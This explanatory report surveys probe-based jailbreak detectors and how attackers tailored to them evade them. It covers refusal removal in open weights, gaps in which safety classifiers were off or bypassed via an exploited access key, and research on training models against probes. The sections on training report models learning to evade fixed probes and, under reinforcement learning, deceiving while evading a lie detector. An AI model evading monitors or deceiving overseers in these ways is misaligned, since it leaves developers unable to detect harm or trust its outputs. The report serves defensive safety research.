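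The SaP detector surrounds the safe activations of one layer with several flat boundaries and flags anything outside them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that an attacker can stay within all of these boundaries and still have "substantial freedom" to look for a harmful answer. Even 50 boundaries would leave at least 4,046 of 4,096 directions unconstrained.

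This geometry overstates what attackers can do, since prompts can't produce every possible activation. A prompt also changes many layers and tokens at once, so keeping one score low may raise another. A probe that reads every layer and checks the whole answer is probably much harder to evade than one that reads a single vector. Even so, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that earlier research has shown optimised attacks can evade activation-based defences.

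### The answer has to remain useful

An attacker who evades the detector still needs an answer that is correct and detailed enough to act on. A disguise that hides the harm from the detector can also make the task harder for the model.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how two disguises affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. Both were of kinds that had defeated Anthropic's earlier guard models. The first cut accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the second cut it to 49%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first disguise therefore removed about 85% of the model's accuracy above guessing, and the second removed about half.

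The loss compounds in tasks with several steps. If a task required five such answers to be correct, and errors were independent, the chance of success would fall from 22% to 0.4% with the first disguise and to 3% with the second. An attacker could ask repeatedly and compare the answers, but someone who needs the model's expertise may not be able to tell which answer is correct.

Future attacks may reduce the model's performance less than these figures show. Because the two disguises differ so much in their effect, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find others that do less damage. Opus 4 also dates from 2025, and a more capable model may perform better under the same disguise.

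The constraint is weaker when safety training is the only defence. Nothing checks what the model writes once it has agreed to help, so it can answer in plain language and the attacker has to disguise only the request.

### Reading the answer as well as the prompt

A detector that also reads the answer is harder to attack if it reads the prompt and answer together. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one guard model for the prompt and another for the answer, so attackers could write exchanges whose harm was only recognisable when both parts were read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single guard model that judges the answer in the context of the prompt, and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities roughly halved.

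The reasoning behind this change is stronger than the measurement, which rests on just 13 vulnerabilities in the old system and 2 in the new one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. Four of the 13 and one of the 2 were universal jailbreaks, which is nearly the same rate per attempt. However, testers needed 100 hours to find the new system's universal jailbreak, compared with an average of 27 for the old system's.

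A probe that runs on the answer doesn't need to read the prompt separately, because attention carries information from the prompt into the answer's activations. If a probe reads only the prompt, the attacker has to pass only one check, before the model has written anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe read only the prompt, and it blocked none of the 300 prompts optimised against it. Kramár and colleagues also used Gemini probes that read only the input, and they call training probes on the model's outputs an important next step.

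### Testing detectors against an attacker who knows them

Someone with copies of both the model and the detector can search for evasive prompts without alerting anyone, then use them on the hosted service. Zhang and colleagues tested four published detectors and their own, MTK, against an attacker with full knowledge of both.

MTK compares a new prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful stored prompts, rather than using a fixed boundary between the two groups. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt's activation, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten closest prompts are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If the 20 closest are harmful and the next ten harmless, it is 25.5. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts then flags any unusual series of averages across the layers. Harmless prompts tend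 to stay close to other harmless prompts at every layer, whereas jailbreaks tend to move between harmful and harmless neighbours from layer to layer.

The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a sample of harmless prompts, then tested the detector on 500 harmless prompts and 500 attack prompts tailored to it. The table shows the results on Llama-2-7B and, for comparison, the detection rate for an untailored attack.

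| Detector | What it examines | Untailored attack: caught | Tailored attack: caught | Harmless prompts flagged in the tailored test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 83% | 4% | 9% |
| SaP | Several boundaries in one layer | 73% | 0% | 6% |
| GradSafe | The model's gradients | 71% | 12% | 3% |
| HSF | Last-layer activations, with a small neural network | 38% | 28% | 4% |
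| MTK | Neighbours at every layer | 95% | 76% | 5% |

HiddenDetect and SaP flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the tailored attacks. Lowering the threshold would not help, because it would catch harmless prompts at least as fast as harmful ones. Performance on the untailored attack was also a poor predictor of performance on tailored ones. Of the four published detectors, HiddenDetect did best on the untailored attack but then lost nearly all its ability to detect harm, while HSF did worst on it but kept the most of that ability. On a second model, Vicuna-7B, all four detected 0% of tailored attacks, and MTK detected 85%.

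MTK's results also show the attacker's trade-off between evasion and usefulness. In one series of tests on Llama-2, the attack put increasing emphasis on avoiding detection. With the least emphasis, 62% of attempts got a harmful answer, but MTK caught 80% of attempts. With the most, MTK caught only 29%, but the share that got a harmful answer fell to 21%. Multiplying the share of harmful answers by the share of attempts MTK missed estimates how often an attempt both evaded detection and got a harmful answer. This gives 12% in the first case, 15% in the second, and at most 19% across all the attacks on MTK. The estimates assume that the two outcomes are independent, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

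MTK may still be less robust than it appears. Its ranking step prevents an attacker from calculating how a small change to the prompt will affect the result, so the researchers had to attack an approximation of it, while they could attack the other four directly. MTK's advantage may partly come from this attack being weaker, and a better approximation could reduce it. The same team designed both MTK and the attacks on it, so an independent test would be more convincing.

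### Running a private copy

People who have downloaded or stolen a model's weights can run the model themselves, so they don't have to fool a hosted service. A detector is a separate program, so it monitors their copy only if the developer publishes it and they choose to run it. The effects of safety training are in the weights, but these people can undo them.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes using a public tool to remove refusals from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The harmfulness of the model's answers to direct requests, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.76. Some training methods, including the one the paper proposes, resist this edit, but a person with the weights can also fine-tune the model on harmful answers.

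Neither defence holds against a capable attacker who has the weights, though safety training still protects a copy that nobody has altered.

Fine-tuning services give customers part of this power without handing over the weights. A customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private version of its model on them. A small number of harmful examples among ordinary ones can weaken the model's refusals while leaving it good at the customer's stated task. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, tested ways of preparing a model for this before any customer touches it. One, called Booster, changes each step of the original safety training:

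g = g(safe) + λ × [g(harm) − g′(harm)]

Here g(safe) is the gradient for the safety examples, g(harm) is the gradient for harmful examples, and g′(harm) is the same gradient as g(harm) but measured after a small trial step towards harm. A large difference between the last two means a little harmful training would make fast progress. Adding this difference, scaled by a constant λ, steers the model towards weights where such training makes less progress.

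After fine-tuning on a mixture that included harmful examples, Llama-2-7B with Booster alone refused five of the ten test prompts (50%), the highest refusal rate among the defences compared. A version that combined Booster with another method refused less often but had the lowest score for harmful content. Akram and colleagues used only these ten prompts and ran each version once, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

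A detector fares better in this situation because the company still hosts the model and can keep the detector running. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so the company has to check that the probe still works on each customer's version. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that such fine-tuning hardly affects the harmfulness signal, which suggests that a probe trained on it may still work.

### Finding a service without the detector

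A hosted model can also lack a detector because someone has left it off. Anthropic disclosed such a case in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with Claude models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

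The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so no reviewer saw the exchanges the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written, and it marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors were deliberately testing the model. Staff read the other 62 and found a few that could have served either harmful or harmless purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

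That conclusion depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Staff read 30 more randomly chosen transcripts, but drew them from the testing exercises, not from the millions that Sonnet 5 had passed. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought. Its previous risk report, in February, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

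In April 2026, some contractors got around the classifiers in a different way. They exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. The Next Web adds that the biological classifiers were not blocking anything there. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

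Average figures hide the danger of such gaps. Suppose a detector covers 99% of a company's traffic and lets 1% of attacks succeed there, while 80% succeed on the uncovered part. If attackers chose a service at random, in proportion to its traffic, their success rate would be

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 80% ≈ 1.8%

but an attacker who finds the gap succeeds 80% of the time. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar point. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had gone around them and had not used a jailbreak.

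Safety training has a clear advantage here because it is built into the model, so nobody can forget to switch it on. It may still have offered limited protection in these cases, since developers also use feedback platforms to test models they haven't finished training. A company can reduce the risk by regularly sending test prompts through every route to its models and confirming that the detector flags them. This check would probably have exposed the gap on the feedback platforms within days.

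Companies also leave some gaps on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that organisations testing its models' hacking abilities, and some early partners, get versions with fewer cyber safeguards. Testers can't measure a model's capabilities if a classifier keeps stopping it. Anthropic has asked organisations that test unreleased models in this way to monitor every run and end any that goes beyond the agreed scope. An attacker might still find the model without its detector at any of these partners, so the protection there depends on the partner's own security.

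### Refitting the probe and keeping it secret

Operators can respond to a successful evasion by refitting the probe. Refitting a weighted sum on the same examples would give almost the same weights, so they first have to discover the new attack and get examples of it. The fitting takes little time, but the other work involved can take much longer. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, with advice from experts, and says that making classifiers resist jailbreaks takes further research and testing.

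Refitting works only if it is faster than attackers can find new weaknesses. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's system, which combines a probe and a guard model, and found one high-risk vulnerability. At that rate, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 43 weeks to find each new weakness, and a group of 20 would need about two. This estimate is very rough because it is based on one success, but it suggests that fixing weaknesses within weeks could protect against individuals but might not stop an organised group. In a related setting, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that a model in training soon learned to evade a fixed probe but not one that the researchers kept refitting.

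Keeping the probe secret helps more when the model is closed. Anyone can run an open model, collect its activations on public examples and fit a similar probe. A prompt that evades the copy may then evade the original. Attackers can't see a closed model's activations, so they have to rely on feedback from the service. Keeping the model's weights secret therefore matters more than keeping the probe's weights secret. Operators should still assume a detector will leak when they test it, because HiddenDetect's fall from 83% to 4% shows how much can depend on attackers not knowing the detector.

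Companies can't guarantee that their weights will stay secret. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown ways of breaking in. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can yet stop those attackers. It also expects theft to become more tempting as it closes the other routes to an unrestricted model. A better detector on the hosted service could push the best-resourced attackers towards stealing the weights, and a detector gives no protection once the weights are stolen.

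### Acting against accounts

Even a detector that misses nearly every attempt can expose a persistent attacker. Suppose it catches only 5% of someone's attempts, independently of one another. The chance that it flags at least one of 100 attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If an operator bans accounts after one flag, a false positive rate of 0.1% would get about 10% of ordinary users banned within 100 requests. If the operator waits for three flags, it catches the attacker 88% of the time and bans only about one in 7,000 ordinary users.

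People who work in security, however, would look more suspicious than the attacker. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, so someone who asked 100 of them would have about a 97% chance of being flagged at least three times. Operators therefore need people or a stronger model to review the conversations before they ban anyone.

Kramár and colleagues suggest supplementing their probes with measures aimed at users, and Anthropic already does this on a large scale. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it doesn't show how many people were attacking the safeguards or how many came back with new accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) tracks the people behind serious abuse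 as named groups, which makes it harder for them to start over. The company told the Associated Press (2026) that it had blocked each malicious activity it identified and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Looking across many requests can also reveal harm that no single request shows, such as a hacking campaign that may consist of hundreds of steps that each look like ordinary technical work. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days for this reason. The company says it has caught several attacks made through stolen accounts or keys only by examining many requests over time. Customers who now pay for a service that stores nothing would lose that privacy.

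Account-level action works best against people who have to experiment on the hosted service. Someone who develops a jailbreak on a private copy of the model may need only one attempt on the hosted model, and a detector that catches 5% of attempts would miss it 95% of the time.

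## Whether a detector can also be used to train the model

A probe scores answers for harmfulness, and developers could adjust the model's weights until its answers no longer score highly. This might correct a model whose answers only look safe, because the training signal would come from the activations instead of the text. But the model could instead learn to evade the probe while staying harmful, which would also leave the operator without a working detector.

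### The argument against training on a monitor

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also known as thezvi, opposed all such training in a March 2025 post called "The Most Forbidden Technique". Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes the core of the argument. An AI produces an output X by some method M, and people analyse M with a technique T. For a probe on a chat model, X is the answer, M includes the activations and T is the probe. The argument then has four steps:

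1. Developers need T to find out when the model is misbehaving.
2. Training on T teaches the model to disguise its thinking and defeat T.
3. Developers then quickly lose sight of what the model is doing, in the ways that matter most.
4. They should therefore train only on X.

Training the model against the detector is the disputed step. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, in a passage Byrnes also quotes, that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces a mixture of more aligned thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect. This leaves open how much of each a given method produces.

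Byrnes accepts the objection for today's language models but thinks a differently built system might escape it. He describes the human brain as storing beliefs and desires separately. In a system like that, a detector could read the beliefs while its score was used to change only the desires, so training would not directly alter what the detector reads. He later added that such a system could still, by chance, deceive in a way the detector misses and be rewarded for repeating it.

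### The argument for trying it

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, rejects a blanket ban on using model internals in training. He defends research on the technique but is undecided about using it on the most capable models. He argues that models need to be trained for situations where good behaviour is hard to specify, and that some requirements may be easier to express through activations than through text, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

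Nanda then points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Current convention allows this for a model's behaviour but discourages it for its written reasoning. He sees no reason in principle to treat activations as off limits, and thinks whether to train on them depends on facts that nobody has established. Training tends to find the easiest change that lowers the loss, so if behaving well is easier to learn than fooling the probe, the probe can be useful even if it is possible to fool.

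He also questions how much would be lost, since he does not yet trust any lie detector enough to check models with it. He expects little immediate danger, because leading companies would find it painful to rebuild their training systems around activations. One commenter disputed that this would be painful, estimating that the changes would take a few days at most.

Another commenter made the stronger objection that training on the activations leaves developers with nothing deeper to check. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the model's written reasoning, and if they train on that, they can still check the activations. Nanda replied that activations can be read in many ways, so if a model evades one kind of probe, another kind may still detect it.

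The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a separate detector would still work after the training. Nanda expected that a model trained against a fixed probe could probably still be monitored with a new one. He was more worried about refitting the probe repeatedly during training, which he thought would train the model more effectively but might eventually produce a model that no probe could read.

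### Using a probe as the only training signal

In September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested both versions on two models that complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which was never trained to refuse, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed.

They first fitted probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, giving every token the label of its answer. Some runs used a single linear probe. Others used 16 probes on a non-linear transformation of the activations and flagged a token if any of the 16 did.

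At each training step the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests. The probes scored every token of the answers at layer 19, and the training program adjusted a small set of added weights to reduce

L = (1/T) × Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β × KL(original ‖ trained)

T is the number of tokens, hₜ is the activation at token t, and zₖ is the score from probe k, with positive values meaning harmful. The first term is zero once every score is −1 or lower. With one probe and three tokens that score 2, −0.5 and −3, the penalties are 3, 0.5 and 0, which average 1.17. The second term limits how far the model moves from the original on ordinary harmless exchanges, and β sets the weight of this term (16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama).

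This loss only requires the model to produce activations that the probes classify as harmless and to stay close to its old behaviour on ordinary requests, without specifying that it should refuse. A run lasted 50 steps, during which the model wrote only 800 answers.

In the "frozen" version, the probes kept their original weights. In the "continuously updated" version, the researchers resumed fitting the probes after every change to the model, on the changed model's activations for the same 1,500 labelled answers.

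### How the models evaded a fixed probe

With frozen probes, the first term of the loss fell to zero, but the models' answers to 100 harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

The models had moved all their activations in the same direction. Adding a vector v to an activation changes a linear probe's score by w·v, where w is the probe's weight vector.

Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. If training adds the same vector v to every activation, with w·v = −3.5, the averages become −1.5 and −5.5. Both are below −1, as the loss requires. But the gap between them is still 4, so the model distinguishes harmful from harmless text as well as before, and nothing has made it less likely to help with harmful requests.

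An operator who kept this probe as a runtime detector would wrongly believe it still worked, when it would pass nearly every harmful answer. Its AUROC would not show the problem, because shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change their order.

If all the activations shift, refitting the probe moves its boundary with them, so the harmful answers are penalised again. The updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training as they followed the changing activations.

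### Results with updated probes

From each run, the researchers kept the version of the model that gave the least harmful answers, among those that retained at least 95% of its general ability. They then tested it on 40 other harmful requests, asked directly and with two kinds of attack. One attack searched automatically for text to add to the request, and the other interfered with the opening of the answer. The table shows average harmfulness.

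| Model and training | Direct request | Automated search | Altered opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no safety training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| One updated probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
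| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| One frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| One updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Updated probes reduced harmfulness far more than frozen ones in every column. The 16-probe version of Llama also resisted altered openings much better than Meta's safety-trained model (0.07 against 0.59). This may be because the probe loss covers every token of an answer, whereas ordinary safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens.

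Small differences in the table mean little. In the table, the Llama model trained with one updated probe scores 0.22 on the 40 direct requests, but elsewhere the paper reports 0.35 for the same model and requests.

The researchers also trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B against probes that detect dishonesty. On 100 prompts that pressed the model to contradict its own beliefs, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe and to 75% with a set of them. General ability stayed about the same.

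### The comparison with DPO and steering

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers gave each one, on Mistral only, the same 500, 750, 1,000 or 5,000 pairs of answers from BeaverTails. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless answer to the same request. Besides DPO, they tested two ways of steering the model's activations while it runs. One adds the average difference between harmless and harmful activations. The other moves an activation back inside the boundaries set by the 16 probes whenever it falls outside them.

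At every data size, both steering methods gave a worse balance of safety and general ability than training did. Probe training also beat DPO with up to 1,000 pairs, but DPO caught up with 5,000. So on ordinary harmful requests, the advantage of probe training is that it needs less data, and a developer with plenty of examples might gain little from it.

Even with more data (5,000 pairs), DPO left Mistral at 0.30 and 0.27 under attack, while training with one updated probe brought it to 0.01 and 0.03 with 750 answers of each kind. This part of the comparison is less strict because the probe-trained models in the table learned from unpaired answers.

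DPO did better in one case, against the automated search on Llama with 750 pairs, where it had the lowest harmfulness score of any method (0.03, compared with 0.07 for the 16 probes). But the same DPO model scored 0.52 when the harmful request came with no attack. The search lowered the score even for the Llama model without refusals, from 0.76 to 0.34, so asking directly produced more harmful answers than using the search. DPO's advantage against the search therefore offers little real protection.

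The low scores of the probe-trained models under this search are also weaker evidence than they seem, because neither attack was designed to account for the probe training. An attack that was could succeed more often.

### What the models wrote instead of refusing

The selected models trained with updated probes refused openly in at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests. Many answers changed the subject or reinterpreted the request. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama treated "bomb" as the name of a dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers, such as a program made of empty placeholders, looked like compliance but contained nothing usable.

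A large share of the replies, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. One reply to a request for a plan to post fake customer reviews was a numbered list of more than 60 empty items. As with circuit breakers, the loss determines which activations the model should avoid but not what it should write instead.

Some replies were coherent but unsuitable for any public service. When a prompt asked how to drive someone to suicide, one model called it a wonderful topic, then mostly listed ways to support a person in crisis. Such a reply can get a low harmfulness score because it gives an abuser no useful help.

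The usual test of over-refusal is also less informative here than it normally is. The probe-trained models refused at most 6% of 250 harmless questions that sound harmful. But a model that rarely refuses anything could still answer a legitimate question about poisons with a recipe or a broken list, and counting refusals would miss this.

Training on probes does not always disrupt the model's text. In the honesty experiment, Qwen's answers stayed coherent, and they improved by challenging false premises or revealing information that the original model had withheld. Developers might also add examples of good refusals, and the researchers suggest that probe training could complement methods that train on text.

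The safety gains were also fragile under fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the 16-probe version of Llama on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. Customers who fine-tuned a probe-trained model for a harmless purpose could therefore accidentally undo its safety.

### Whether a new probe still detects harm

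After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes on the models trained with updated probes. The AUROC on held-out answers was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the models before training, so detection performance had dropped very little. New probes worked about as well on the models trained with frozen probes.

This supports Nanda's expectation about frozen probes. It is also some evidence against his greater worry, about repeated refitting, but he was concerned that models would become unreadable eventually. Fifty steps on models of 7 and 8 billion weights can't show what would happen in a much longer run, or in a larger model with more ways to rearrange its activations.

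The held-out answers came from BeaverTails, not from the trained models, so the result shows only that the models still represent harm when they process harmful text from elsewhere. An operator needs to know whether a probe would catch a harmful answer that a jailbreak got out of one of these models, and the test does not directly show that. An AUROC in this range also doesn't guarantee a usable detector.

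Mowshowitz's second step therefore holds in the frozen runs, where the models learned to defeat the probe. His third step did not follow in these experiments, because a new probe recovered the signal.

### Probe scores as labels or rewards

The method above sends the gradient through the probe, so the gradient shows which change in the activations would lower the score. Developers can also use a probe indirectly, to choose which of several answers the model should prefer or to reward whole answers. There is then no gradient from the probe to show how the activations should change, but training can still reward the model for answers that happen to evade the probe.

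*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares using a probe directly and indirectly to fine-tune Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. In the indirect method, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and a probe selected the least and most toxic replies to each comment as a preference pair for DPO. In a separate run, an ordinary text classifier selected the pairs.

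| DPO pairs chosen by | Toxic replies afterwards | AUROC, older unused probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. Training with the text classifier reduced toxicity the most, but it also left the model hardest to monitor, even though it involved no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe score leads the model to keep the features the probe uses, but they did not test this explanation. They ran each version once and describe the results as noisy, so the exact ranking may not replicate.

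Fine-tuning the model on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies to 38%, and adding a frozen probe's score directly to the loss reduced this only to 35%. Frozen probes also gave poor results on harmful requests.

Indirect use can also fail. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, fitted a lie detector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and used it to label training data. They assumed that people reviewing answers prefer a lie unless the detector warns them, so they gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1.

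If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average lie earns

2 × (1 − d) − 1 × d = 2 − 3d

which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever d is above one third. But a model need not tell average lies. If it discovers a kind that the detector misses, it earns 2 points every time, even when d is 90%. The outcome should therefore depend on how freely the model can search for such lies, as well as on how many the detector catches.

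In the experiments, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own answers, could produce models that deceived more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its honest starting point. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and explores much less, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

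Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the original model's activations, not on those of the model in training. Models trained against frozen probes evaded the probes by shifting their own activations. That could not have worked here, so Cundy and Gleave's models must have evaded the detector through the wording of their answers. Reading activations from an unchanged copy of the model therefore stops a model from evading the detector by shifting its activations, but not by changing its wording.

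In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also read activations from an unchanged copy of the model and found no sign of evasion. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Probes flagged doubtful claims in answers by Gemma-3-12B, the model tried to correct or retract them, and other probes scored the attempts. To discourage meaningless text that scored well, the researchers multiplied this score by ratings for legibility and relevance.

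The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 points of this came from the trained model making fewer errors. Another 35 came from inserted corrections reducing errors in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply become more cautious. The reward probes also selected corrections about as well when run on the trained model's activations.

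A strong attraction of this approach is its low cost. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that judging the same attempts using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000. They think the desired behaviour was easier for their model to learn than fooling the probes, as Nanda's argument requires, but they accept that longer training might change this. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could be harder, because if the model has already learned to comply, rewording a harmful answer to fool the probe may be easier than learning to stop giving it.

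The type of probe may also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner in which models trained with reinforcement learning evaded standard linear probes but not probes that use attention or take the highest score over all tokens.

### Checking the detector after safety training

In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, detection fell most after training on text alone, so rechecking a detector after safety training matters even for developers who never use a probe in training.

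The easiest check is to run the retrained model on labelled examples and measure the old probe's miss rate and false positive rate at its current threshold. If all the scores have shifted by about the same amount, resetting the threshold may be enough. If the scores of harmful and harmless examples now overlap more, the developers have to refit the probe. If a newly fitted probe is also much worse than the old one was, the training has made harm harder to detect, and they may prefer a different training method.

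The test examples should include harmful answers written by the retrained model, which testers can collect by attacking it with the detector switched off. Developers who train on a probe should also keep some labelled examples and at least one other kind of detector out of training. Otherwise they would be judging the model by the same measure it has learned to satisfy.
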